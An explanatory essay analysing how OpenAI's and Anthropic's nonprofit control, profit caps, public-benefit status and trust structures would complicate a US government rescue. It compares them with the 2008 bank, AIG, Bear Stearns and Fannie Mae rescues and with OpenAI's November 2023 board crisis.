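# How nonprofit control, capped profits and public-benefit status complicate the rescue of a frontier AI company

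## What did the rescue tools of 2008 assume about the firm being rescued?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Both raise money by selling shares, but investors don't have the final say at either company. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors who run OpenAI's business. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The stated aim of both arrangements is to let someone other than the shareholders put safety or the public good ahead of profit.

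Nonprofit control, capped profits and public-benefit status would face an unusual test if a frontier AI company ran out of money and the US government decided to save it. The best-known American rescues date from 2008, when officials bought shares in failing firms, pressed them to sell themselves to stronger buyers and, where a statute allowed it, took them over. The share purchases and company sales worked because banks and insurers had a conventional structure, in which whoever held enough shares could decide what happened to the firm.

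### The "backstop" debate

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live event that she expected a federal "backstop" for the financing of the company's data centres, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*. Such a backstop is a guarantee that the government will repay the loan if the borrower cannot, so lenders accept a lower interest rate. Friar withdrew the remark the same night, in a post quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*: "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point."

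David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, responded the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported both statements and noted that OpenAI had recently submitted a policy paper asking for data centres to qualify for federal manufacturing incentives, another form of public help. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials said on 7 November that a backstop was not being considered.

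Some people thought from the start that the comparison with 2008 was wrong. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argued that nothing in technology is "too big to fail" and that failure is part of how Silicon Valley works. That holds for most start-ups but is less convincing for a company whose suppliers and landlords have borrowed heavily in the expectation of its payments. Critics have concentrated on this debt. Within two weeks, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House describing a familiar pattern in which firms borrow until their failure would crash the economy and then turn to taxpayers (*Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, Senate Banking Committee, 2025). A year later, the same complaint also comes from the right. *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (Horowitz, 2026) accuses Republicans of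 leading the drift towards a rescue of debt-funded data centres.

The administration has become more open to owning shares in AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case from the left days earlier. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting each leading AI company contribute 5% of its equity. By the autumn Trump had ruled out nationalising the labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic and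 the administration both deny having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

None of this is a rescue, but a government buying a stake in a healthy company uses the same instrument as one rescuing a failing company, and it needs many of the same parties to sign.

The bailout argument returned in earnest in November 2026, as investors sold AI shares. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, issued a press release, *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), urging Democrats to reject public money for the industry in advance and under any circumstances. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, think a rescue has already begun. They borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts (cash, credit guarantees) and covert ones (looser rules, tax relief, protection from competitors). They count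 as covert a permitting bill that has passed the Senate and a decision by securities regulators to exempt some data-centre debt from key requirements. They concede that the bill contains no explicit bailout language, so the label depends on how one reads its purpose. The distinction is still useful because looser rules help a company without needing its agreement, so its unusual governance only gets in the way when the government wants shares or a sale.

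Then, on 23 November, the board of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, days after rejecting his offer to return from a scandal with national-security implications. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in an interview, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia acknowledged input from senior levels of the government and that its shares rose more than 30% that day. No public money went into Nvidia, so it is a stretch to call this the first government bailout of the AI industry, as some critics did. Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026) quotes Sanders demanding that "Big Tech oligarchs", and not taxpayers, cover any failures. The president got the board of a conventional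 listed company to reverse its decision within days, without buying a share.

### Putting money in: the banks and AIG

In an equity injection, the government puts money into a company in return for shares or rights to shares. The money absorbs losses and, unlike a loan, has no repayment date.

The largest example began on 14 October 2008, when the Treasury announced that it would buy up to $250 billion of shares in banks. Congress had authorised the funds eleven days earlier. Under pressure from officials, nine large banks agreed to take the first $125 billion, and the programme eventually invested about $205 billion in 707 institutions.

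The Treasury bought preferred stock, whose holders must receive dividends before common stockholders do and often have no vote. Under the standard terms, a bank owed dividends of 5% a year for five years and 9% after that, an increase meant to push it to buy the government out. The bank also gave the Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set in advance, for common stock worth 15% of the investment.

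A bank that received $10 billion when its shares stood at $30 would pay the Treasury $500 million a year, rising to $900 million from the sixth year. The Treasury would also hold warrants to buy $1.5 billion of stock at $30 a share, or 50 million shares. If the share price later reached $50, the Treasury could gain $1 billion by using the warrants, so taxpayers would share in the recovery they had paid for.

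Officials did not want to run the banks. The Treasury could vote its preferred shares only on a few matters that would damage those shares' rights, and it promised not to vote any common shares it obtained through the warrants. The government could elect two directors only if a bank missed six quarterly dividends.

One clause in the Treasury's term sheet left shareholders free to refuse consent but made refusing cost them money. Some banks needed a shareholder vote before they could issue the stock behind the warrants, which let the government buy shares at a set price. The Treasury paid these banks without waiting for the vote. If shareholders had still not agreed after six months, the set price fell by 15%, and it fell again every six months, up to a total cut of 45%.

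The government took control of American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold huge amounts of protection against losses on mortgage securities. When rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, it owed its trading partners more cash collateral than it could raise. The next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend it up to $85 billion for two years, secured on its assets, at 8.5 percentage points above the benchmark interbank lending rate. AIG's board agreed that evening to give the government 79.9% of the equity and a veto over dividends in exchange for the loan.

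The government's 79.9% stake in AIG was equivalent to issuing roughly four new shares for every old one, so an investor who had owned 10% of the company now owned about 2%. AIG's charter did not authorise nearly enough common stock for this, and raising the limit would have required a shareholder vote. The deal instead used preferred stock, which the directors could create without a vote. This stock voted alongside the common shares and could later convert into them. Three trustees held it for the benefit of the Treasury. Officials also chose AIG's new chief executive. Shareholders later sued over the terms, but they had no way to block them at the time.

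### Arranging a sale: Bear Stearns

In a forced sale, officials arrange or press for the firm's sale to a stronger buyer, usually within days. The government may contribute no capital, but it often has to take on some of the buyer's risk.

Bear Stearns was an investment bank that funded itself with very short-term loans, and in the second week of March 2008 its lenders stopped renewing them. On Friday 14 March the New York Fed lent it $12.9 billion, through JPMorgan Chase, to keep it operating until the weekend. By Sunday evening JPMorgan had agreed to buy the whole firm for $2 a share, compared with Friday's closing price of $30. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had pushed for a low price because he did not want the public to see the government rescuing shareholders. To make the purchase acceptable to JPMorgan, the Fed agreed to finance up to $30 billion of Bear's hardest-to-sell assets.

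A flaw in the contract let Bear's shareholders reject the offer of $2 a share and hold out for more while keeping JPMorgan's guarantee of Bear's trading obligations. The guarantee took effect immediately, so that other firms would keep dealing with Bear on Monday morning, and it would have continued for a time even if the shareholders voted the sale down.

On 24 March JPMorgan and Bear Stearns signed a new agreement at $10 a share. JPMorgan agreed to bear the first $1 billion of losses on the assets the Fed was financing, which left the Fed lending about $29 billion. Bear also issued 95 million new shares to JPMorgan, equal to 39.5% of the enlarged total. The merger needed approval from a majority of all shares, so JPMorgan, voting its own block, needed only another 10.5 percentage points, or about one in six of the shares held by others.

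Stock-exchange rules would normally have required a shareholder vote before Bear issued so much stock. Bear used an exception for cases where a delay would endanger a company's survival. The shareholders approved the merger on 29 May, and a New York court later rejected a challenge to the arrangement.

Bear's directors created most of the votes they needed by issuing new shares. They could do this because Bear's votes came with ordinary shares, and the board had the power to issue more.

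### Taking over without asking: Washington Mutual and Fannie Mae

For some firms the government could skip this bargaining. Washington Mutual was a savings bank with about $307 billion in assets, and its depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in the ten days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. On 25 September 2008 its regulator closed it and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits, as receiver. The FDIC sold the banking business to JPMorgan the same day for $1.9 billion, without asking the parent company's shareholders. The parent company filed for bankruptcy the next day.

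When the FDIC becomes receiver of an insured bank under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, it acquires the rights and powers of the bank and of its shareholders, directors and officers. It can transfer the bank's assets and debts without anyone's approval. From that moment, the FDIC controls the bank regardless of its charter.

Fannie Mae was a shareholder-owned company that Congress had created to support the mortgage market. Three weeks earlier, on 6 September, its regulator had placed it and its sister company, Freddie Mac, in conservatorship, a form of official control meant to keep a firm running. Here too, the regulator took over the powers of shareholders and directors. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion in return for preferred stock and warrants to buy 79.9% of its common shares at a price close to zero.

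Fannie Mae's directors consented to the takeover under heavy pressure. The statute made it easy for them to consent by protecting them from shareholder lawsuits if they agreed in good faith. It also gave the regulator other grounds for acting without their consent.

No comparable statute is known to cover AI developers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act covers insured banks and savings institutions, and the 2008 law used on Fannie Mae covers that company, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks. State insurance regulators can take over insurers. After the crisis, Congress created another procedure in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but it applies only to large financial companies whose collapse would threaten the financial system. A firm that is not already under bank-style supervision usually qualifies as a financial company only if at least 85% of its revenue comes from financial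 activities. A company that sells access to AI models falls far short of that threshold.

Congress also narrowed the lending power that officials used to rescue AIG. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, and not to save a single failing company.

Congress might close this gap during a crisis, since it can write a seizure statute quickly when frightened. Fannie Mae's regulator acquired its power on 30 July 2008 and used it less than six weeks later. Until Congress acts, officials who want to rescue OpenAI or Anthropic would first have to get the people in control to agree, as they did with AIG and Bear Stearns.

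### What the officials could take for granted

Four features of the rescued firms made that agreement obtainable, and officials in 2008 hardly needed to think about them.

The rescue tools of 2008 assumed that shares carried control, so whoever bought a large enough stake in a firm could expect to decide its future. The government's stake in AIG came with most of the votes, and JPMorgan's new block of Bear Stearns shares came with 39.5% of that firm's votes. Even in the bank programme, where the Treasury didn't want control, it had to promise in the terms not to vote the common stock it could acquire through its warrants, because that stock would otherwise have given it votes.

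In 2008, the directors of failing firms answered to shareholders, which gave officials most of their leverage. A director who must protect shareholders will find it hard to turn down $2 a share for Bear Stearns, or a fifth of a surviving AIG, if the alternative is a bankruptcy on Monday that leaves shareholders with nothing. The threat of bankruptcy is weaker against a director with a duty to a mission, who could conclude that a sale to the wrong buyer would be worse and could have a respectable legal argument for saying so.

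A rescuer could also dilute the owners or buy them out. Bear Stearns's shareholders held a financial claim, and when they objected to JPMorgan's price, the bank raised it. AIG's owners lost four-fifths of their claim and kept the rest. In both cases the owners clearly wanted money, which the rescuer could provide or take away. It is harder to know what to offer a holder whose shares carry votes but no right to money.

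Finally, the rescues relied on consent that boards could give within hours or days. AIG's board had one evening to decide, and Bear Stearns's had a weekend. Bear's shareholders did not vote until ten and a half weeks after the first agreement, but the Fed's lending and JPMorgan's guarantee kept the firm operating in the meantime.

Lehman Brothers shows what happened when a buyer could not get consent in time. On the weekend of 13 September 2008, the British bank Barclays was close to buying Lehman. The purchase required Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades immediately, but British listing rules required Barclays' shareholders to vote on such a guarantee, which would have taken weeks. The British regulator would not waive the vote, and nobody in Washington would provide the guarantee in the meantime. Lehman filed for bankruptcy that Monday. The British authorities had other reasons to be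 wary of the deal, so the vote may not have been the only obstacle, but the delay was enough to prevent the rescue the US government preferred.

### Three legal forms that the tools did not have to deal with

The control arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic use three legal forms that played no part in the deals of 2008.

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It can earn money and hold shares in other companies, but it cannot pay its profits out to the people who run it, and it must use its property for the purposes in its charter. If it is a charity, a state attorney general can go to court to enforce those purposes. The OpenAI Foundation is a charitable nonprofit corporation. A rescuer can buy its assets, including its shares in OpenAI's business, but cannot buy the Foundation itself, because it has no stock to dilute and no shareholders to accept an offer, as Bear Stearns's shareholders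 did in 2008 after JPMorgan raised its offer from $2 to $10 a share.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of other people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, introduced the form in 2013. OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, and Anthropic are both PBCs. Shareholders still elect the board of a typical PBC, so officials could inject equity into one much as they did with the banks. The difficulty at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from who holds the stock with the right to elect directors.

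In an ordinary trust, the trustees look after property for particular beneficiaries, as the three trustees at AIG did when they held shares for the Treasury. A purpose trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. Its trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a majority of Anthropic's directors but carries no right to dividends or sale proceeds. A rescuer could therefore double its offer for the company without giving the trustees any personal reason to accept.

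## How did OpenAI's capped-profit company work, and what did the 2023 crisis show about rescuing it?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with a research laboratory. By 2018 its directors had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted. In March 2019 they created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn profits up to a ceiling, and anything above that belonged to the charity. The capped-profit company lasted until October 2025, with a few changes of legal name.

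OpenAI's capped-profit company never had to be rescued from insolvency, but it nearly fell apart in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and almost all the staff threatened to leave. That week is the best evidence of how much pressure outsiders could put on a board they had no power to elect.

### Investors who came second

The investors were limited partners, who supplied money but had no general right to run the firm. The nonprofit, as general partner, managed the business through its board. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about paying investors.

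Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the later restructuring, has pointed out that this duty came from a contract, the company's operating agreement. The parties could therefore rewrite it, and they did so in 2025.

The same agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Investors also couldn't count on dividends, because the company was under "no obligation" to make a profit and could put all its cash back into research, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general.

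OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. The University of Michigan, for example, invested $20 million and could collect up to $2 billion, according to a court exhibit described in Particle.news' *Court Filing Shows Michigan’s Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet* (2026). OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later ones to be lower. By 2021 Altman was describing the caps as "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects the public statements. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by early 2023, had a target return of $92 billion, or about seven times its investment.

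Even these caps were high. In July 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's cap was larger than 90% of public companies and so neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Her email is among more than 200 court documents that GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed in early 2026.

### Who got paid, and when

If an investor puts in $1 billion under a 100-fold cap, it can receive at most $100 billion in total. If it is the only investor, the company has no debts, and someone buys the whole business for cash, the investor receives all the proceeds until it reaches that limit, and the nonprofit receives the rest.

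| Value of the company | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | nothing |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| $5 trillion | $100 billion | $4.9 trillion |

When the total is $50 billion, the investor has made 50 times its money and the cap has not yet reduced its return. The nonprofit controls the company but receives no money from it until the total passes $100 billion. At $5 trillion, the nonprofit receives 98% of the total.

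The actual contracts were more complicated. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes the order of payment, based on documents that Fortune had seen. The first investors would get their original capital back. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and after that 49% until it reached $92 billion. Other investors and employees would take another 49% until they had earned about $150 billion. Once everyone had reached their caps, the profits would go to the nonprofit.

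David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, added up these claims as an expert witness for Elon Musk, the co-founder who sued OpenAI over its turn to profit. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports his total as $275 billion. That total included the nonprofit's own capped claim of $6.08 billion, or about 2%. The nonprofit would have received about $231 billion if the company had paid out $500 billion under these terms, but probably no more than $1 billion if it had paid out $50 billion.

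The caps were also due to rise. Microsoft's was set to grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in under four years. If all the caps had grown at that rate, the amount owed to others before the nonprofit received anything would have risen from $275 billion to $1.7 trillion after ten years.

### What a rescuer would have been buying

Return to the simple company with one investor, and suppose it runs out of cash. A rescuer puts in $10 billion. Afterwards there is an 80% chance that the business will be worth $50 billion, an 18% chance of $500 billion and a 2% chance of $5 trillion. The rescuer wants to get its $10 billion back on average, ignoring interest. Any of these three deals would do that:

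| Terms for the $10 billion | Receives if worth $50 billion | Receives if worth $500 billion | Receives if worth $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in line, capped at the sum invested | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Behind the old investor, capped at five times | nothing | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 4.35% of the company in ordinary shares, with no caps for anyone | $2.2 billion | $22 billion | $217 billion |

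A rescuer that ranks behind the old investor collects nothing until the company is worth more than $100 billion. It loses everything four times out of five, so it needs a five-fold return the rest of the time to break even. With a two-fold cap, it would expect to get back $4 billion of its $10 billion, and only a government with motives other than profit would agree to that. A profit cap takes away the payoff from the one-in-fifty chance of a $5 trillion company. That chance provides more than two-fifths of the average payoff on the ordinary shares, which look like a tiny stake for so much money.

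Being paid first is the safest deal for the rescuer, but in the bad case it cuts the old investor's payout from $50 billion to $40 billion. An old investor with a veto would therefore want something in return.

Microsoft had a veto over some decisions at OpenAI's capped-profit company. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, reported by GeekWire, lists the "Major Decisions" that needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. A rescuer that asked to be paid first would almost certainly have needed Microsoft's approval, even though it had no seat on the board.

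The preferred stock and warrants that the Treasury took in its 2008 bank rescue would have suited OpenAI's capped-profit company poorly. Warrants are worth most when a company's value rises sharply, which is when the profit cap would have removed most of their value. The preferred stock would also have been weak, because the nonprofit's directors decided whether OpenAI paid investors at all. A rescuer would have had to negotiate fixed payment dates into an agreement designed to avoid them.

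### Five days in November 2023

Much of what the public knows about the crisis comes from Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in spring 2026. The trial produced sworn testimony and many messages, although Musk's side chose many of the exhibits. According to Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict doesn't settle who was right about 2023.

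On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board voted 4-0 to dismiss Altman as chief executive (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026). The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and he resigned within hours. Sutskever had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the pattern included Altman's resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026).

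Microsoft learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. By Saturday evening, its lawyers had prepared a subsidiary that could take in OpenAI's staff and was ready to register on Monday morning. On Sunday night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that it would hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the staff would cost roughly $25 billion, including replacements for their OpenAI stock. Nadella acknowledged in testimony an offer of up to $29 billion, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026).

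Employees then signed a letter promising to leave unless Altman returned. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Exec Explains Why He Tried to Do a Coup* puts the number of signatories at 738. Sutskever also signed, although he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. He told the court that he had feared the company would be destroyed, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary".

Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman did not get his seat back at first, and he agreed to an investigation into his dismissal.

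Witnesses gave different accounts of what Microsoft asked for. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. McCauley said in recorded testimony that Nadella had contacted directors to ask for a return to the earlier leadership, according to Blockport's *Nadella*, a short trial report that is not a strong source. Both accounts could be true if Nadella asked without insisting.

The choice of new directors is better documented, but its meaning is disputed. On the Tuesday, Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask about possible directors. Nadella answered "No" to one, and Microsoft's technology chief wrote "Strong strong no" about another. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion, that the board could have ignored it, and that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Musk's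 lawyer described the same messages as a for-profit giant picking a charity's directors. Taylor answered that the outgoing board technically appointed its successors. He is right about the procedure, but the messages make it hard to believe that the outgoing board was choosing freely.

Within days of Altman's dismissal, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that the board had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about merging the two companies and taking Altman's job. The report cited one person with direct knowledge. Amodei quickly declined the job. Two years later, Sutskever said in a deposition that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). He recalled that other directors were much keener than he was and named Toner as the one who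 suggested it. Toner publicly disputed this, as Marketing AI Institute noted. It seems safe to say that the two companies discussed a merger, but accounts of who wanted it conflict.

A merger was consistent with OpenAI's 2019 announcement, which had said that it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. But the partnership agreement required Microsoft's approval for a merger. Sutskever attributed the collapse of the merger talks to "practical obstacles", which probably included the investors' agreements.

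### Did the board's control hold?

One reading is that the board's formal control held against pressure from investors. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but could not call a vote, replace a director or delay Sam Altman's dismissal. One of its executives said in a deposition that it had "zero voting rights." The officials who dealt with Bear Stearns in 2008 could get control through its shares, but OpenAI had no such route. Only the directors who had made the decision could reverse it.

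Mathews (2023) gave the opposite reading during the crisis. She wrote that if the board asked Altman back and then resigned, it would prove that the structure had failed to take a large company's money while staying free of its control. The board did bring Altman back, and three of the four directors resigned.

The second reading is the better guide to a rescue. The board controlled a legal entity, but most of what made it valuable could leave. The staff could have continued their work at Microsoft, which already had the supercomputers that trained OpenAI's models and a licence to its technology. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave far more credible and "changed the calculus" for directors weighing how best to serve the nonprofit's mission, as Luciano-Adams reported.

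Toner's answer also qualifies the idea that mission-bound directors are harder to pressure than ordinary ones. In 2023 the directors could have let the company fail for the sake of the mission, but they didn't. They could tell themselves that a charity with no researchers has no mission left to pursue, which gave them much the same reason to give in as the board of a failing bank that has to agree to a rescue before markets open on Monday.

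Not every determined outsider could do the same. In 2023 the staff and the largest investor wanted the same outcome, and the board could grant it with a single vote. An equity injection or a sale needs more approvals. Employees might also disagree about such a deal, particularly if the buyer were a rival or the government. Their motives in 2023 are disputed too. OpenAI's 2025 letter was a response to petitioners who said that staff were protecting their own stock, a claim OpenAI called outrageous.

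A shortage of cash would also change the pressure from employees. In 2023 OpenAI could still pay them, and they threatened to leave to win concessions from the board. In an insolvency they would leave because their stock was worthless and a competitor was hiring, and no concession would stop them. The nearest parallel in 2008 is the run on Washington Mutual's deposits. A competitor with $25 billion and enough computing power could hire most of the laboratory's staff without buying the company, so officials would have to arrange a rescue before that happened.

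### Why the caps went

The caps eventually made it hard for OpenAI to raise money. The company told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors in its recent rounds had declined because it could not offer ordinary, easily understood equity. Those who did invest set conditions. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company dropped the caps, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. A later financing led by the Japanese group SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing that change by the end of 2025. Microsoft's veto also covered the change, so OpenAI had to reach terms with Microsoft before it could get SoftBank's money.

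Altman gave a different reason in public, writing that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one laboratory might dominate, but made less sense with many strong competitors. The journalist Garrison Lovely was unconvinced. He argued in Obsolete that caps limit returns only if a company does extraordinarily well, so investors who fought to remove them must have thought this possible. He also quotes Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, who argued that a limit of 100 times the money invested does not really restrict fundraising.

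Zingales's point holds for OpenAI's 2019 investors but is much weaker for those it was seeking in 2024, when the company was valued at $157 billion. A new investor with a cap of about seven times their investment, like Microsoft's, would have reached it at a valuation of roughly $1.1 trillion, ignoring dilution. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. OpenAI never published the full list of caps, so outsiders can't say exactly at what valuation each would have begun to limit returns, but late investors were probably fairly close to reaching theirs.

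The October 2025 recapitalization removed the caps and turned the company into a public benefit corporation. Investors previously had a right to a limited share of profits. They now own ordinary stock with uncapped returns, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains, and all stockholders share in any rise in value in proportion to their stakes. A rescuer can therefore ask for the kind of deal in the last row of the table above, which the old agreement ruled out.

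The nonprofit also exchanged its claim. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says it gave up about 2% of the equity plus everything above the caps, and received 26% plus a warrant of undisclosed size. On Schizer's figures, and ignoring the warrant, the yearly increases in the caps and the investors who came after 2023, the nonprofit is better off with 26% if the company is worth less than about $364 billion. Above that it is worse off, and at $5 trillion it has given up most of what its old claim would have been worth.

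A rescue would take place at the low end of that range. If OpenAI's value fell to $50 billion, the old nonprofit would have had perhaps $1 billion at stake and little financial reason to haggle over a rescuer's terms. The Foundation's 26% would still be worth $13 billion, and issuing new shares to a rescuer at a distressed price would take some of that value from a charity.

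## Who controls OpenAI now, and whose consent would a rescuer need?

The recapitalization that removed OpenAI's profit caps also nearly removed the nonprofit's control. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept some shares, but *Not For Private Gain* found nothing in the plan that gave the nonprofit more power than any other minority shareholder. Officials rescuing that company would have dealt with a fairly ordinary board chosen by shareholders.

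Two state attorneys general had a say because the nonprofit is a charity. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, the nonprofit's legal home, opened a review in October 2024, a few weeks after news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control. She hired an investment bank to analyse the deal and worked with Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In May 2025 the nonprofit's directors changed course, and OpenAI (2025) told Bonta's office in a letter that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a significant shareholder. The letter mentions consultation with civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

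The deal closed on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the business. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) ("the California memorandum"), a six-page agreement signed the day before the deal closed, is the best public guide to what that control consists of.

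### Who owns the shares

At closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's at around $135 billion and reported that Microsoft had kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. Anyone who bought OpenAI before then would have to share the technology with Microsoft.

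The Foundation's percentage has since shrunk because OpenAI has sold a lot of new stock. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and its *Scaling AI for everyone* valued the Foundation's stake after that round at over $180 billion, a little over 21% of the company's $852 billion valuation. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, describes a November round that could reach $20 billion, too little to change the percentage much. The Foundation therefore probably owns about a fifth of the company, worth around $260 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation. Microsoft's current share is harder to estimate because it also bought stock in March.

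The Foundation owns very little besides its OpenAI holdings. According to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion. Those rights presumably come from its warrant, which gives it extra shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The warrant would be worth almost nothing if OpenAI collapsed.

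So the Foundation could not rescue OpenAI with its own money. It has also promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI risks, and it would struggle to pay that if its OpenAI stock became worthless. The Foundation's directors put the mission first, but this promise gives them a charitable reason to care about the price, which a rescuer can use in bargaining.

### The stock that appoints the board

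The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N common stock, which is separate from its 21% stake. Only the Foundation holds Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation can also replace them at any time.

The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares in OpenAI and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar for a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. A rescuer could therefore buy every ordinary share, including the Foundation's, without gaining the right to appoint a single director. A stake like the 79.9% that gave the government control of AIG would not give a rescuer control of OpenAI.

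Class N may be a single share. Bracy describes it that way, and Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the company's charter authorises 17,870,000,001 common shares, which looks like a round number plus one.

Ordinary shareholders have some power over directors. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, reports that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director. The other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

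The Foundation's ordinary shares count in a removal vote. If votes match ownership and the Foundation opposes the removal with its 21%, supporters need 66.7 of the remaining 79 percentage points, or about 84% of everyone else's shares. At closing, when the Foundation had 26%, supporters would have needed 90%. Microsoft could probably defeat the attempt by not voting.

Even a successful vote to remove directors would achieve little. OpenAI Group's board appears to have nine members, so shareholders could remove three in a year, and the Foundation would choose their replacements. A government with a large block of shares could threaten to remove individual directors, but it could not install its own candidates.

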